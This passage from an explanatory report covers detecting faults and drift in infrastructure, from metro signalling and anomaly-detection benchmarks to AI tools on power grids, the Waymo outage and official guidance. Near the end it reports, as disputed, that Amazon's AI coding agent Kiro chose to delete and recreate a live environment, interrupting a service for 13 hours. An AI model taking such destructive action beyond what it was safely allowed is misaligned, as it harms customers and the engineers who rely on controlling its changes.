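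A fault that lasts five days, like the one at Fort Totten, would fall entirely between two 15-day reviews about two times in three.

Checking only a sample of the records saves time and works well when a fault affects nearly every train. Any three hours of data from the last five days at Fort Totten would have included trains that the track section failed to detect. Intermittent faults are much harder to catch this way. If a section loses a train ten times a month and trains run for 600 hours a month, a three-hour sample has only about a 5 percent chance of including any of those losses. The Rosslyn section lost trains intermittently for years, so sampling might have missed the fault for a long time.

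### Why comparing with last time misses a trend

A reviewer who reads the records one period at a time usually looks for changes since the last review, and can miss a slow change every time.

The manufacturer of Metro's track equipment asked for voltage readings every quarter, and an adjustment if one was "radically" different from previous readings, but didn't define "radically". Suppose a technician takes it to mean a change of 10 percent, and the voltage starts at 100 and falls by 3 units a quarter.

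| Quarter | Reading | Change since last quarter | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 97 | −3.0% | −3% |
| 2 | 94 | −3.1% | −6% |
| 3 | 91 | −3.2% | −9% |
| 4 | 88 | −3.3% | −12% |
| 9 | 73 | −3.9% | −27% |

A technician who compares each reading with the previous one sees a change of less than 4 percent each time, while one who compares it with the first reading would act after a year. More frequent reviews would make the drift harder for the first technician to notice, because readings 15 days apart would differ by only about half a percent. The relearning baseline has the same problem, except that here a person resets the baseline at every review.

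A graph of all the readings would show the slope. A reviewer can also compare each new reading with those taken just after installation or a verified repair.

Metro's engineers found a real trend like this when they went through the records of the section with the repeated repairs. Its transmitter voltage had been falling from May 2006 to August 2008, but the graph couldn't show why. They concluded that one of the section's parts was defective and replaced it, but the section kept losing trains until technicians replaced the electronic modules in August 2009.

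A trend plot also helps only if it shows the right quantity. The inspection crew at Fort Totten compared the voltage with historical records and found it normal, but the fault was in the shape of the signal, which the routine tests didn't measure.

### Counting repeats and comparing sites

A reviewer can count how often an intermittent fault, such as a sticking gauge, returns. A depot might make it a rule to replace any safety instrument that fails three times within 30 days. If the 14 episodes at Buncefield were evenly spaced, this rule would have required a new gauge in mid-September, 12 weeks before the explosion.

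The count includes only the failures that people record. If the supervisors had recorded only every second episode, three recorded failures would have spanned 31 days, and the rule would never have applied. Halving the entries can remove the warning altogether. Entries therefore have to be quick to make, and staff have to make one even when they have fixed the problem themselves.

Reviewers also need to count faults by symptom instead of by suspected cause. The engineers at Rosslyn suspected a cable, so a later search for cable faults would have missed the problem at Fort Totten. A search for trains that the system had failed to detect could have found it.

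Comparing sites can reveal a fault that looks like bad luck at any one of them. From late October to the end of December 2009, Metro's technicians tested 1,482 track sections for the stray signal that had caused the crash. The signal reached the receiver in 82 of them, or about one in 18, though it was strong enough to need correction in only eight. Someone with the results for the whole railway would suspect the design, but a technician responsible for a few dozen sections might have found one or two cases and treated each as a local oddity.

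North Hyde needed an even simpler check, a list of every reading in the most serious category with no completed repair listed. After the fire, National Grid began reviewing all its recorded oil samples to make sure staff had taken the appropriate action. NESO recommends that energy companies regularly review outstanding items, especially where they rely on people to follow up by hand.

After the crash, Metro also began daily runs of the program that searches for vanished trains, and engineers reviewed the results each morning and evening, seven days a week. On that schedule, the fault that began early on 17 June 2009 would probably have reached an engineer the same day. Reviewing the results took less effort than the 8,000 weekly alarms might suggest. Engineers first tested 96 sections that the program had flagged or that shared an equipment room with a flagged section, and 20 of them had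 the same kind of interference as Fort Totten. However, the program can flag a section only after it has lost a train, so the first time that happens, avoiding a collision still depends on a driver seeing the train ahead in time.

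## Tests of software that watches for drift

Metro's program for finding vanished trains looked for one known fault. Most monitoring software that researchers test is more general. It calculates what each reading should be and raises an alarm when the readings are no longer consistent with one another.

### Checking a tank against its meters

Suppose a water tank has a floor area of 200 square metres, a level sensor, and flow meters on the pipes in and out. Every hour a program does the following:

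1. It predicts the change in level from the flow meters. A net inflow of 20 cubic metres should raise the level by 20/200 metres, or 10 cm.
2. It subtracts the measured change from the predicted one. The difference is called the residual.
3. It adds the residual to a running sum and takes off 1 cm for ordinary measurement error, without letting the sum fall below zero. (This is the CUSUM again.)
4. It raises an alarm if the sum exceeds 5 cm.

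| Hour | In, m³ | Out, m³ | Predicted change | Measured change | Residual | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | +10 cm | +8 cm | 2 cm | 1 cm |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | +5 cm | +2 cm | 3 cm | 3 cm |
| 3 | 60 | 70 | −5 cm | −6 cm | 1 cm | 3 cm |
| 4 | 60 | 80 | −10 cm | −13 cm | 3 cm | 5 cm |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 0 | −2 cm | 2 cm | 6 cm: alarm |

If the level started at 3 metres, it has stayed between 2.89 and 3.10, so an ordinary level alarm would not sound. Yet about 4.4 cubic metres an hour are missing. The tank may be leaking, but an outflow meter that reads low or an inflow meter that reads high would produce the same table. Operators can tell from the drift alarm that the readings are inconsistent, but not which instrument is wrong.

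The 1 cm allowance also hides slow faults. A level sensor that drifts by half a centimetre an hour would never set off this alarm, although it would be 84 cm out after a week. The program could instead start from a level measured by hand and add up the flow since then. That would expose the drifting sensor, but errors in the flow meters would also add up. An inflow meter that reads 1 percent high would put the prediction 50 cm out in a week.

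Most plants are more complex than a single tank, so researchers often use neural networks to learn from past data how the readings depend on each other. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, trained networks to predict the next readings of every sensor and actuator from the last 50. The program averages the squared errors and raises an alarm if the result exceeds 99.95 percent of the averages from a sample of normal data. With one reading a second, this threshold still flags about 43 seconds a day when nothing is wrong.

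### Monitors for machine-learning controllers

When the controller is a machine-learning model, engineers can also monitor the model, most directly by counting its errors. Suppose its error rate doubles from 5 percent (40 of 800 predictions) to 10 percent (20 of the next 200). In a single comparison, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in 100. A method called ADWIN (adaptive windowing) compares older and newer errors at many possible dividing points, so it needs a larger gap before it reports a change. It then discards the older errors. Until it finds a change, it keeps adding to its history, so it can eventually detect a slow decline that a baseline of only the last 30 days might miss.

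Tests that measure a model's errors can't be run until the outcomes are known. An engineer can check a forecast of the next hour's water demand an hour later, but other predictions take months to check. Suppose a model that predicts whether a pump bearing will fail within 90 days starts to get worse on 1 March. Engineers will learn of a mistake if a bearing fails early, but they can't count a prediction of "no failure" as correct until the 90 days are over, so the results for 1 March won't be complete until 30 May. If the test then needs 40 days of results, it will flag the change on 9 July, more than four months after it began. Some outcomes are never known, because staff who replace every bearing the model flags don't find out which ones would have lasted.

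Tests on inputs avoid the wait. They compare recent readings with the model's training data and flag a change in the average, the spread or the overall distribution. But inputs can change without making the model's decisions worse. This could happen if light fuel made up 10 percent of the bearing model's training data and now makes up 60 percent of what the pumps carry.

| Situation | Errors before | Errors now | Input test |
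|---|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong 2% of the time on either fuel | 2% | 2% | Flags a change |
| It is wrong 2% of the time on heavy fuel and 10% on light | 2.8% | 6.8% | Flags a change |
| The fuel mix stays the same, but new bearings fail at lower vibration | 2% | Perhaps 8% | Finds nothing |

The test gives the same warning in the first two situations, though only one of them needs a repair, and it misses the third. It can also be too sensitive. With 10,000 independent readings, it will easily detect a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, which may not matter. A program that tests 43 signals every day, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, will raise about three false alarms a week.

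Engineers can also run a simpler model beside the complex one and flag cases where the two disagree more than usual. They can do this without knowing the true outcomes, and a simple formula is easy to inspect. But somebody still has to work out which model is wrong, and the company presumably bought the complex model expecting it to be right in some cases where the simpler one is wrong.

### The water-network competition

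*Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes BATADAL, a 2017 competition and one of the few tests that scored how quickly programs detect a problem. Seven teams received simulated hourly SCADA data, with 43 signals, from C-Town, a model of a real water network. The data included one year of normal operation and a further, partly labelled set containing seven attacks. The organisers then tested the programs on 2,089 hours of data with seven new attacks, each lasting 30 to 100 hours.

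The speed score is 1 minus the average share of an attack's duration that passed before the program flagged it. The overall score gives equal weight to speed and to how correctly the program classified each hour.

| Main method | Attacks found | Speed score | Attack hours flagged | Normal hours flagged | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic simulation | 7 | 0.965 | 95% | 0.3% | 0.970 |
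| Outlier tests, neural network and PCA | 7 | 0.958 | 92% | 4.1% | 0.949 |
| PCA | 7 | 0.936 | 84% | 0.3% | 0.927 |
| Neural networks that forecast tank levels | 6 | 0.857 | 89% | 2.7% | 0.894 |
| Rule checks, then deep learning | 7 | 0.835 | 86% | 32% | 0.802 |
| Control rules and statistical patterns | 7 | 0.885 | 33% | 0.8% | 0.773 |
| Classifier trained on labelled attacks | 3 | 0.429 | 40% | 12% | 0.534 |

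(PCA, or principal component analysis, summarises many related readings with a few combinations of them. Readings that those combinations can't reproduce count as abnormal.)

The best programs clearly worked on these data, but the lower scores are less impressive than they look. Taormina and colleagues point out that an alarm that is always on would score 0.75 overall. A high speed score is even easier to get, so it means little without the column for normal hours. A program that flagged a random third of all hours would take two hours on average to flag an attack, which gives a speed score of about 0.96, the same as the second-place team.

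The winners estimated how much water customers were using, simulated the network's physics, and compared the results with the SCADA readings. This is the tank calculation on a much larger scale. The organisers gave every team the computer model that generated the data, an advantage no water company has. Taormina and colleagues warn that irregular demand and uncertainty about pipes and pumps could make the method harder to use in practice.

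Later work has not obviously improved on that result. *Hybrid Temporal Differential Consistency Autoencoder for Efficient and Sustainable Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports a score of 0.9555 for a small neural network and cites 0.9587 for an earlier one. Both models score slightly below the winners but require much less knowledge of the monitored network.

The simulation also leaves out some of the aftereffects of a fault. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) notes that the system returns to its normal cycle immediately after an attack meant to make a tank overflow. A real tank would need time to get rid of the excess water. A monitor that kept its alarm on during that time would be right, but the competition would count those hours as false alarms.

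### Credit for a whole event

SWaT is a small six-stage water-treatment plant in Singapore, used as a testbed. Its staff recorded normal operation and then carried out a series of attacks by changing sensor readings or the states of pumps and valves. Researchers usually report results on these data as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged readings that belong to an attack) with recall (the share of attack readings that the program flagged).

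For years, many tests of this software applied a rule called point adjustment before scoring. If a program flags at least one reading during an attack, the scorer treats every reading in that attack as flagged. This is sensible in that one alarm may be enough to alert an operator, but the scorer still counts false alarms one at a time. A program that flags one reading at random is therefore credited with 500 correct answers if the reading falls in a 500-reading attack, but with only one error if it falls in normal data.

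Suppose attacks that each last 500 readings make up 12 percent of the data, and a program flags 1 percent of all readings at random. The program has a 99 percent chance of hitting each attack at least once. With point adjustment, its recall is 99 percent and its precision is 93 percent. Its F1 score is 0.96, compared with 0.02 without the adjustment.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) demonstrated the problem in theory and by experiment, showing that random scores could match the best published methods. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, repeated the comparison on SWaT:

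| Method | F1 with point adjustment | F1 without |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.963 | 0.218 |
| Anomaly Transformer (deep learning) | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| MERLIN (searches for unusual stretches) | 0.934 | 0.217 |
| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 |
| GDN (deep learning) | 0.866 | 0.810 |

Random guessing scores highest with the adjustment, but without it PCA, a much older and simpler method, beats every published deep-learning model tested. A program that flagged every reading would also score roughly 0.218, so MERLIN's 0.934 did not come from detecting attacks. Sarfraz and colleagues then trained simple linear models to imitate the deep ones and found almost no loss of accuracy. GDN's score, for example, fell only from 0.810 to 0.808. This suggests that a simple model could serve as a reference, at least on data like these.

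Even the unadjusted scores overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because Sarfraz and colleagues, as is common, chose the threshold that worked best on the test data, which an engineer setting up a monitor can't do. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports an F1 score of only 0.35 for PCA on SWaT. The two studies probably differ in several ways, but the gap between their scores shows that a buyer can learn little from a published score without knowing how it was calculated.

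Researchers have proposed many replacements for point adjustment, and some have problems of their own:

- A delay limit gives credit only if the program flags the attack within a set number of readings. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) finds this much harder to satisfy by guessing. It also suits operators, who could set the limit to the time they have to respond.
- *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) gives more credit for earlier flags. The leading models scored below random guessing on SWaT, which the paper takes as a sign that they detect attacks poorly. It could equally mean that the measure still rewards lucky early flags.
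- Affiliation-F1 gives credit for flags close to an attack. On SWaT, *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm* reports 69 out of 100 for random guessing and 62 for PCA.

In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested the replacement measures on six other datasets. With only one try, a random detector could not easily score well on any of the measures. But reporting the best of three random tries brought its affiliation-F1 close to the best real detector's score on a quarter of the series. Measures based on precision and recall were much less vulnerable to this.

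Papers still compare scores that may not be comparable. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) reports an F1 score of about 0.98 on SWaT and compares it with 0.88 and 0.94 from other papers. Unless all three used the same data, threshold rule and adjustment, the ranking means little. *PhaseNet++* (2026) declines to use point adjustment, but it scores windows of time instead of single readings, so its results aren't comparable with those either. Sarfraz and colleagues say researchers should stop using SWaT as a benchmark because it is flawed. Their case relies partly on a personal communication from another researcher, which is weak support for abandoning a dataset, but the scoring problems alone are reason enough to distrust SWaT's published rankings.

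### Pointing to the right component

A monitor that identified the faulty component would help with diagnosis, which practitioners struggled with in the 2025 interviews by Fung and colleagues.

The 2024 study by Fung and colleagues covered 156 manipulations, 67 of them in SWaT and a related testbed called WADI, and 89 in a simulated chemical plant. Earlier work had suggested that identifying the right component was nearly solved, but the evidence was much narrower. One study identified it in eight of ten SWaT attacks, out of the 32 that SWaT contains, using only a short list for each.

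The simplest way to explain an alarm is to rank the components by how far each reading was from its prediction when the alarm sounded. With the best of five detection models, this ranking put the manipulated component first in 39 percent of the attacks the model detected and in the top ten in 68 percent. With two models that predict each sensor only from its own history, it put the manipulated component first in 8 and 18 percent.

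Timing explains much of this. In one SWaT attack, the attacker falsified a chemical sensor's reading. The error was too small to set off the alarm, but the plant reacted by shutting down part of the process, and the alarm came more than 100 seconds later. By then many healthy components had unusual readings too. An alarm in the first few seconds comes too early, because the program's input is still mostly normal data. The best explanations usually came from alarms between 50 and 99 readings after the start of an attack, but only ten of the best model's 103 alarms fell in that interval.

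Fung and colleagues also tried more elaborate methods, including LEMNA, which fits a simpler model around the alarm to estimate how much each reading contributed. At the moment of the alarm, LEMNA ranked the manipulated component about 25 percent of the way down the list on average. This ranking improved to 11 percent when the researchers gave it data that began exactly with the attack, and it did about as well on attacks that the monitor had missed. These methods may be more useful in log review than during the alarm, because an operator in the middle of an incident doesn't know when the fault began, while an engineer with the historian can try several starting points.

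Small manipulations were harder to explain than large ones. That is bad news for drift, which starts small.

Seven practitioners rated how useful such lists would be, on a scale from 1 to 5. A list of ten components scored 4.3 if it left out the right one 5 percent of the time, 2.9 at 20 percent, and 1.6 at 40 percent. A list of all 34 components, which always includes the right one, scored only 2.4. The lists were hypothetical, but the best combination of methods left out the right component roughly 20 percent of the time on SWaT, so current tools seem to be "moderately useful".

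More recent methods have also had uneven results on SWaT. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists results for 24 attacks, and the method's top three candidates included at least one manipulated component in 14 of them. *ShaTS* (2025) suggests a less ambitious target, which is to identify the right stage of the plant rather than the exact component. When the attacker manipulated the first tank's inlet valve, the method named the tank's level sensor instead but identified the right stage, and an operator who goes to the right tank has a good chance of finding the valve.

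All these scores compare a list with the record of the attack. To learn whether the list saves operators time, researchers would have to give it to them and measure how long they take to find the fault, including when the list is wrong.

### Language models that review plant data

An operator who gets a list of suspicious sensors still has to work out what they have in common, and researchers have begun to use language models for this. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) describes one such system. A language model first produces rules for normal operation, such as what a tank level should do while its inlet valve is open. When readings look abnormal, the system describes their level, trend, variability and shape. It then looks up the rules that apply to the current state of the pumps and valves, finds the strongest contradiction between the readings and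 the rules, and writes a short explanation.

In the published example, an attacker manipulated the inlet valve in SWaT's first stage from about 1,750 to 2,700 seconds into the recording. The system began flagging that stage about 80 seconds after the attack started, and its explanation agreed with the attack log. An operator can check a readable rule more easily than a list of error scores. But one successful diagnosis can't show how often the explanations are wrong. The analyst's explanation at Marshall was also clear, technically informed and consistent with the alarms, but it was wrong.

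A harder test is whether a reviewer can tell real trouble from harmless alarms. *HydroJEV* (2026) tests this on 107 stretches of BATADAL data. Its other experiments compare language models that review alarms on their own with ones that work as part of a chain of checks. An accuracy of 80 percent on 107 cases has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so only large differences between reviewers would be convincing.

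Old benchmarks pose an extra problem when the detector is a language model, because its training data may include the answers. *PIA* (2026), which compares AI agents with standard detectors on BATADAL, sensibly gives all of them only the year of data without attacks and keeps every attack for the evaluation. But BATADAL's organisers published the attack schedules years ago. Researchers could avoid the problem by creating new attacks, which shouldn't be difficult because the software that simulated the originals is public.

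### What the test data leave out

BATADAL has one year of normal operation with regular demand. A recent SWaT benchmark, in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), contains 449,919 samples, or about five days at one sample per second. Neither is long enough to show what happens when a town grows, a factory closes or a utility replaces half its pumps. Over several years, such normal changes could easily be larger than the faults a monitor is meant to detect.

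The tests also leave out maintenance. Technicians isolate tanks, run pumps by hand and feed test values into sensors, all of which can look like an attack. If they worked on each of C-Town's 43 signals twice a year, that would average more than one such event a week. The monitor could ignore components on the work schedule, but it would then miss errors in them when somebody is most likely to introduce one, as happened at Optus and Fort Totten.

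Most attacks in public datasets are also sudden and large. The BATADAL attack that most resembles wear, found in the training data, cuts a pump's speed to 90 percent of normal, but does so all at once.

False alarms seem like a minor problem in these tests because attacks are so common. BATADAL's test network was under attack 19 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the hours flagged by the second-placed program were hours of actual attack. If a network were under attack for only nine hours a year, that share would fall to about 2 percent, and staff would have roughly 360 wrongly flagged hours a year to investigate. The winning program would wrongly flag about 26, which one engineer could probably manage.

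Taormina and colleagues suggest comparing the damage from attacks with the savings from a detector. *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) makes a similar comparison easier for water leaks by reporting the hours of leakage that each method missed and the volume of water lost. A manager can weigh those figures against the cost of sending out a crew, which is hard to do with an F1 score.

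### When the monitor uses the same sensors

A monitor that uses the controller's sensors will share their errors. When our station's pressure sensor reads 3 bar low, the reading still matches the set point of 60 bar, so a program that compares the two detects no error. A simpler reference model that uses the same reading will recommend the same wrong pump speed, so comparing the two models won't reveal the error either.

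Related measurements can help reveal drift. A program that predicts the pressure from pump speed, flow and fuel density would calculate 63 bar, leaving a residual of 3 bar. The BATADAL results give some support for this approach. In four of the seven test attacks, the attackers hid their work by falsifying the SCADA display, often by replaying readings from a day or two earlier, but the top three programs still found all four. Taormina and colleagues expect programs that analyse many signals together to be able to find such attacks because the attacker alters only some of the readings.

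But if engineers trained the program on data recorded after the sensor had started to read low, the program would have learned to expect 60 bar at this pump speed. A second gauge that the controller doesn't use would still read 63.

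## AI systems in service: deployments, incidents and official requirements

Those tests mostly used recorded data, but machine learning is also used on live infrastructure. Operators can ignore a drifting model that only gives advice, but if the model takes action itself, someone has to notice the problem and have a way to switch the model off.

### Choosing among plans in a Dutch control room

The GridOptions tool, which TenneT uses in a control room in the Netherlands, advises operators on ways to prevent congestion, meaning that a line would have to carry more power than it safely can. Operators can relieve a line by switching connections at substations so that the power takes another route. This costs almost nothing, but *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, explains that grid companies make little use of it because there are so many possible combinations. Twenty switches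 with two positions each allow more than a million.

The tool searches the combinations for the next 24 hours and gives operators several plans with different strengths. In a more recent paper, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, score day-ahead plans on four criteria. One is how heavily the worst-affected line would be loaded if any single component failed, and another is the number of switching actions. An operator might see three plans like these (the figures are invented):

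| Plan | Switching actions | Highest line loading, as forecast | Highest loading if flows are 10% above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 98% | 108% |
| B | 3 | 92% | 101% |
| C | 6 | 85% | 94% |

The screen would show only the first three columns. No plan is best on both criteria, so the operator has to weigh safety margin against five extra switching actions. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who include one of the tool's developers, argue that this uses operators' expertise better than a single recommendation does and makes them less likely to trust the tool too much or too little. The argument is plausible but based on the tool's design, and they report no measurements of how operators choose.

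Having a choice of plans also doesn't protect against an error that all of them share. If the forecasting model has drifted and now underestimates flows by 10 percent, plans A and B will both overload a line. Operators could detect the error by comparing yesterday's forecast loadings with the measured ones, but not by comparing the plans with each other.

The first version lacks some features that would help operators notice such errors. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list uncertainty estimates, alerts when the tool proposes an action it has never proposed before, and a way for operators to enter their own plan for comparison. With the last of these, an operator could enter a plan that worked last week. If the tool now predicted an overload under similar conditions, either the grid or the tool would have changed.

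Operators choose the plan and carry it out themselves. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say developers should explore more independent modes only after the current version has proved reliable, robust and explainable.

AI is also usually used for advice elsewhere on the grid. NESO reviewed tools that plan switching and found that current ones are still in test environments or give limited support in control rooms, and that developers have not connected them to grid companies' SCADA systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning as a source of real-time insights and recommendations for ERCOT's operators.

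The vendor Air Space Intelligence (2026) announced that it would provide decision support to National Grid in the north-eastern United States, starting with siting new equipment, planning for extreme weather and mapping outages. The company says its software will evaluate millions of scenarios and make recommendations that help people act faster. This press release describes planned work, so it isn't evidence that anyone has become faster.

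Other projects are still research. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that an American national laboratory and Amazon's cloud division are testing assistants for grid operators. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that several of the 278 projects the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026 concern grid operations. Hendrik Hamann, one of the scientists involved, said that billions of scenarios are plausible and that operators today analyse only a few. If a program examines billions, operators will be able to check its conclusion but not the search that produced it, a problem Bainbridge warned about with much simpler computers.

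### Programs that act by themselves

AI systems more often act directly in small, local tasks. According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, some modern local controllers run small pre-trained models that balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state.

In 2018, Google said that a program it had developed with the AI company DeepMind was directly adjusting the cooling in several of its data centres. An earlier version had only recommended settings to staff. The local control system checked the program's instructions against safety limits, and operators could take back control.

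Similar programs now manage heating and cooling in other commercial and industrial buildings, according to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*. RAND modelled their effect on the European grid during one very cold week. In the model, the programs more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 percent. These results show why grid companies might want many buildings to respond automatically.

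So many small controllers are hard to oversee because nobody sees the whole effect. Suppose 10,000 buildings use the same program, and an update makes each draw 5 kilowatts more at six in the evening. A building manager would hardly notice the increase, but the grid operator would see an extra 50 megawatts of demand, with no sign of where it came from.

One operator's AI program can also disturb another operator's baseline. In thousands of power grid simulations, RAND researchers gave AI to more and more grid operators, and the performance of the whole grid began to slip. The operators with AI chose from a wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to interpret the unexpected moves. An overseer may therefore see a neighbour's behaviour get worse when nothing has failed. Real operators can telephone each other, which might reduce the problem.

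| System | What the program does | Who acts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | Proposes switching plans | Operator | In use in a control room |
| Air Space Intelligence at National Grid | Recommends plans and maps outages | Planners and operators | Announced by the vendor in 2026 |
| Assistants at the American laboratory | Support decisions in emergencies | Operator | Under test |
| Heating and cooling programs | Adjust buildings' equipment | The program | In use |
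| Waymo's robotaxis | Drive, and sometimes ask a person to confirm | The program | In use |

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, expect AI in infrastructure to gradually replace human labour, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. The table is too short to show a trend, but for now the grid tools in it that are closest to the control room leave the action to the operator.

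### San Francisco, December 2025: too many requests at once

Waymo's robotaxis depend on fixed infrastructure but don't control it. They drive themselves, but in unclear cases a car can send a question to a remote employee. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) calls these employees "fleet response" agents.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally asked a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion. As the outage went on, Waymo suspended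 the service and had its cars pull over.

SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a city agency's account of a March 2026 hearing, describes the consequences. More than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In one case the company took almost an hour to respond to the city's emergency staff.

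Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars there were for each remote employee, so outsiders can't calculate the detection and response delays. Invented figures can still illustrate how such a backlog forms. Suppose the employees can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receive 200, but a power failure raises that to 900.

- The backlog grows by 300 an hour. After two hours, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait an hour.
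- If requests then drop back to 200 an hour, the employees clear 400 of the backlog each hour and need another hour and a half to catch up.

Managers would have had no warning from the usual workload, since at 200 requests an hour the employees are busy only a third of the time. The trouble starts when a single event makes hundreds of cars request help at once. A car that stops at a junction can also block other cars, which may then need help themselves, and someone has to work out which car should move first. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and that remote assistance may struggle to untangle them if it treats each car independently.

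The queue may not explain every stalled car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. A car that loses its connection can't get an answer, even if an employee is free. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure".

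Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early on out of caution, and that they worked in smaller outages. It has since begun giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It told the hearing that it had also set up a system for dealing with the most important problems first. In the invented example, halving the requests to 450 an hour would prevent the backlog. But the cars would then make more of these decisions without a person, including any a person would have corrected.

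### A cloud outage and a disputed cause

In February 2026, the Financial Times attributed a mid-December 2025 interruption in part of Amazon's cloud business to an AI coding agent, a program that can change software and computer systems by itself. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let the agent, Kiro, make certain changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours.

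Amazon rejected this account within days. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. In its full statement, quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second event "entirely false". Amazon later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

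The two accounts are closer than the argument suggests, since an agent can choose to delete something but succeed only because someone gave it too much access. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage. But people and agents may differ in how likely they are to choose deletion as a repair, so a level of access that was tolerable for experienced engineers may be unsafe for an agent.

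The 13-hour interruption includes the repair, so its length is weak evidence of how quickly anyone noticed the problem. The lack of customer complaints is mildly reassuring about the harm, but it also means Amazon had to rely on its own staff and monitoring to find the problem.

A separate dispute followed in March over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that, according to CNBC, the reference to AI disappeared before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause was unrelated to AI. Outsiders can't settle this without records of who or what made each change.

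### What the security agencies advise

Records of that kind are among the things that CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies recommend in their guidance on AI in operational technology. The guidance isn't law. The section on monitoring asks companies to:

- keep an inventory of AI components and of everything that relies on them
- log the inputs and outputs of each one, under an identity distinct from that of any person or ordinary machine
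- define a known good state, or limits for safe behaviour, so that staff can tell when to repair the system or restore it from a backup
- find out how many false alarms to expect and compare them with the number of true ones
- agree on measures of performance and review them regularly with vendors and operators

Giving the agent a separate identity would make log review much easier. If its changes appear under an engineer's name, a reviewer can't count them or tell whether they are increasing. The comparison of false and true alarms in the official advice is the base-rate calculation again.

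The agencies give the example of a program that predicts when equipment will need downtime. They suggest applying statistical process control to its predictions to find outliers. That would catch a sudden jump, but a company would do better to add a cumulative sum to detect slow drift.

The agencies also advise companies to keep updating their models with new plant data. This can correct model drift, but as with the relearning baseline, the model may come to treat a fault as normal. The known good state helps guard against this if the company saves it before retraining and compares the old and new models on the same data.

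False alarms from AI can cause unnecessary shutdowns, and the agencies warn that they also add to operators' mental load, distract them and may lead to further mistakes. Relying on AI can also make operators too comfortable, so that they miss safety information when the AI does. The guidance therefore recommends training operators to check the AI's output against other sources, such as vibration and temperature sensors or their own senses. At our pumping station, that might mean sending a technician to listen to the pump.

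Loss of manual skill is a particular problem because the agencies also want companies to fall back on conventional automation or manual control when an AI system performs badly. If a model fails once every two years and five crews share the shifts, each crew will face a failure about once in ten years. A company that plans to fall back on manual control therefore needs to schedule practice.

The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, since they can produce plausible but false information. This clearly applies to a model that would shut a valve. It is less clear whether it applies when an operator decides from a model's summary of 200 alarms, because an alarm left out of the summary can't influence the decision. Access to the full alarm list gives the operator some protection, but only if there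 is time to read it.

The agencies give companies no figures for how quickly staff should notice model drift or respond to it. This is understandable because the guidance covers every sector, but each company has to choose its own limits. The agencies also acknowledge that it is unclear whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial plants.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

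The European Union's AI Act turns some of this advice into legal duties for systems that it classifies as high-risk. In infrastructure, these are AI systems used as safety components in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A program that decides when to close a gas valve for safety would probably count, while one that schedules invoices would not. Tools like GridOptions are harder to classify. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that a full risk assessment, including what the law requires, is a first step that has yet to be taken.

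The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the start of the high-risk duties for these uses to 2 December 2027.

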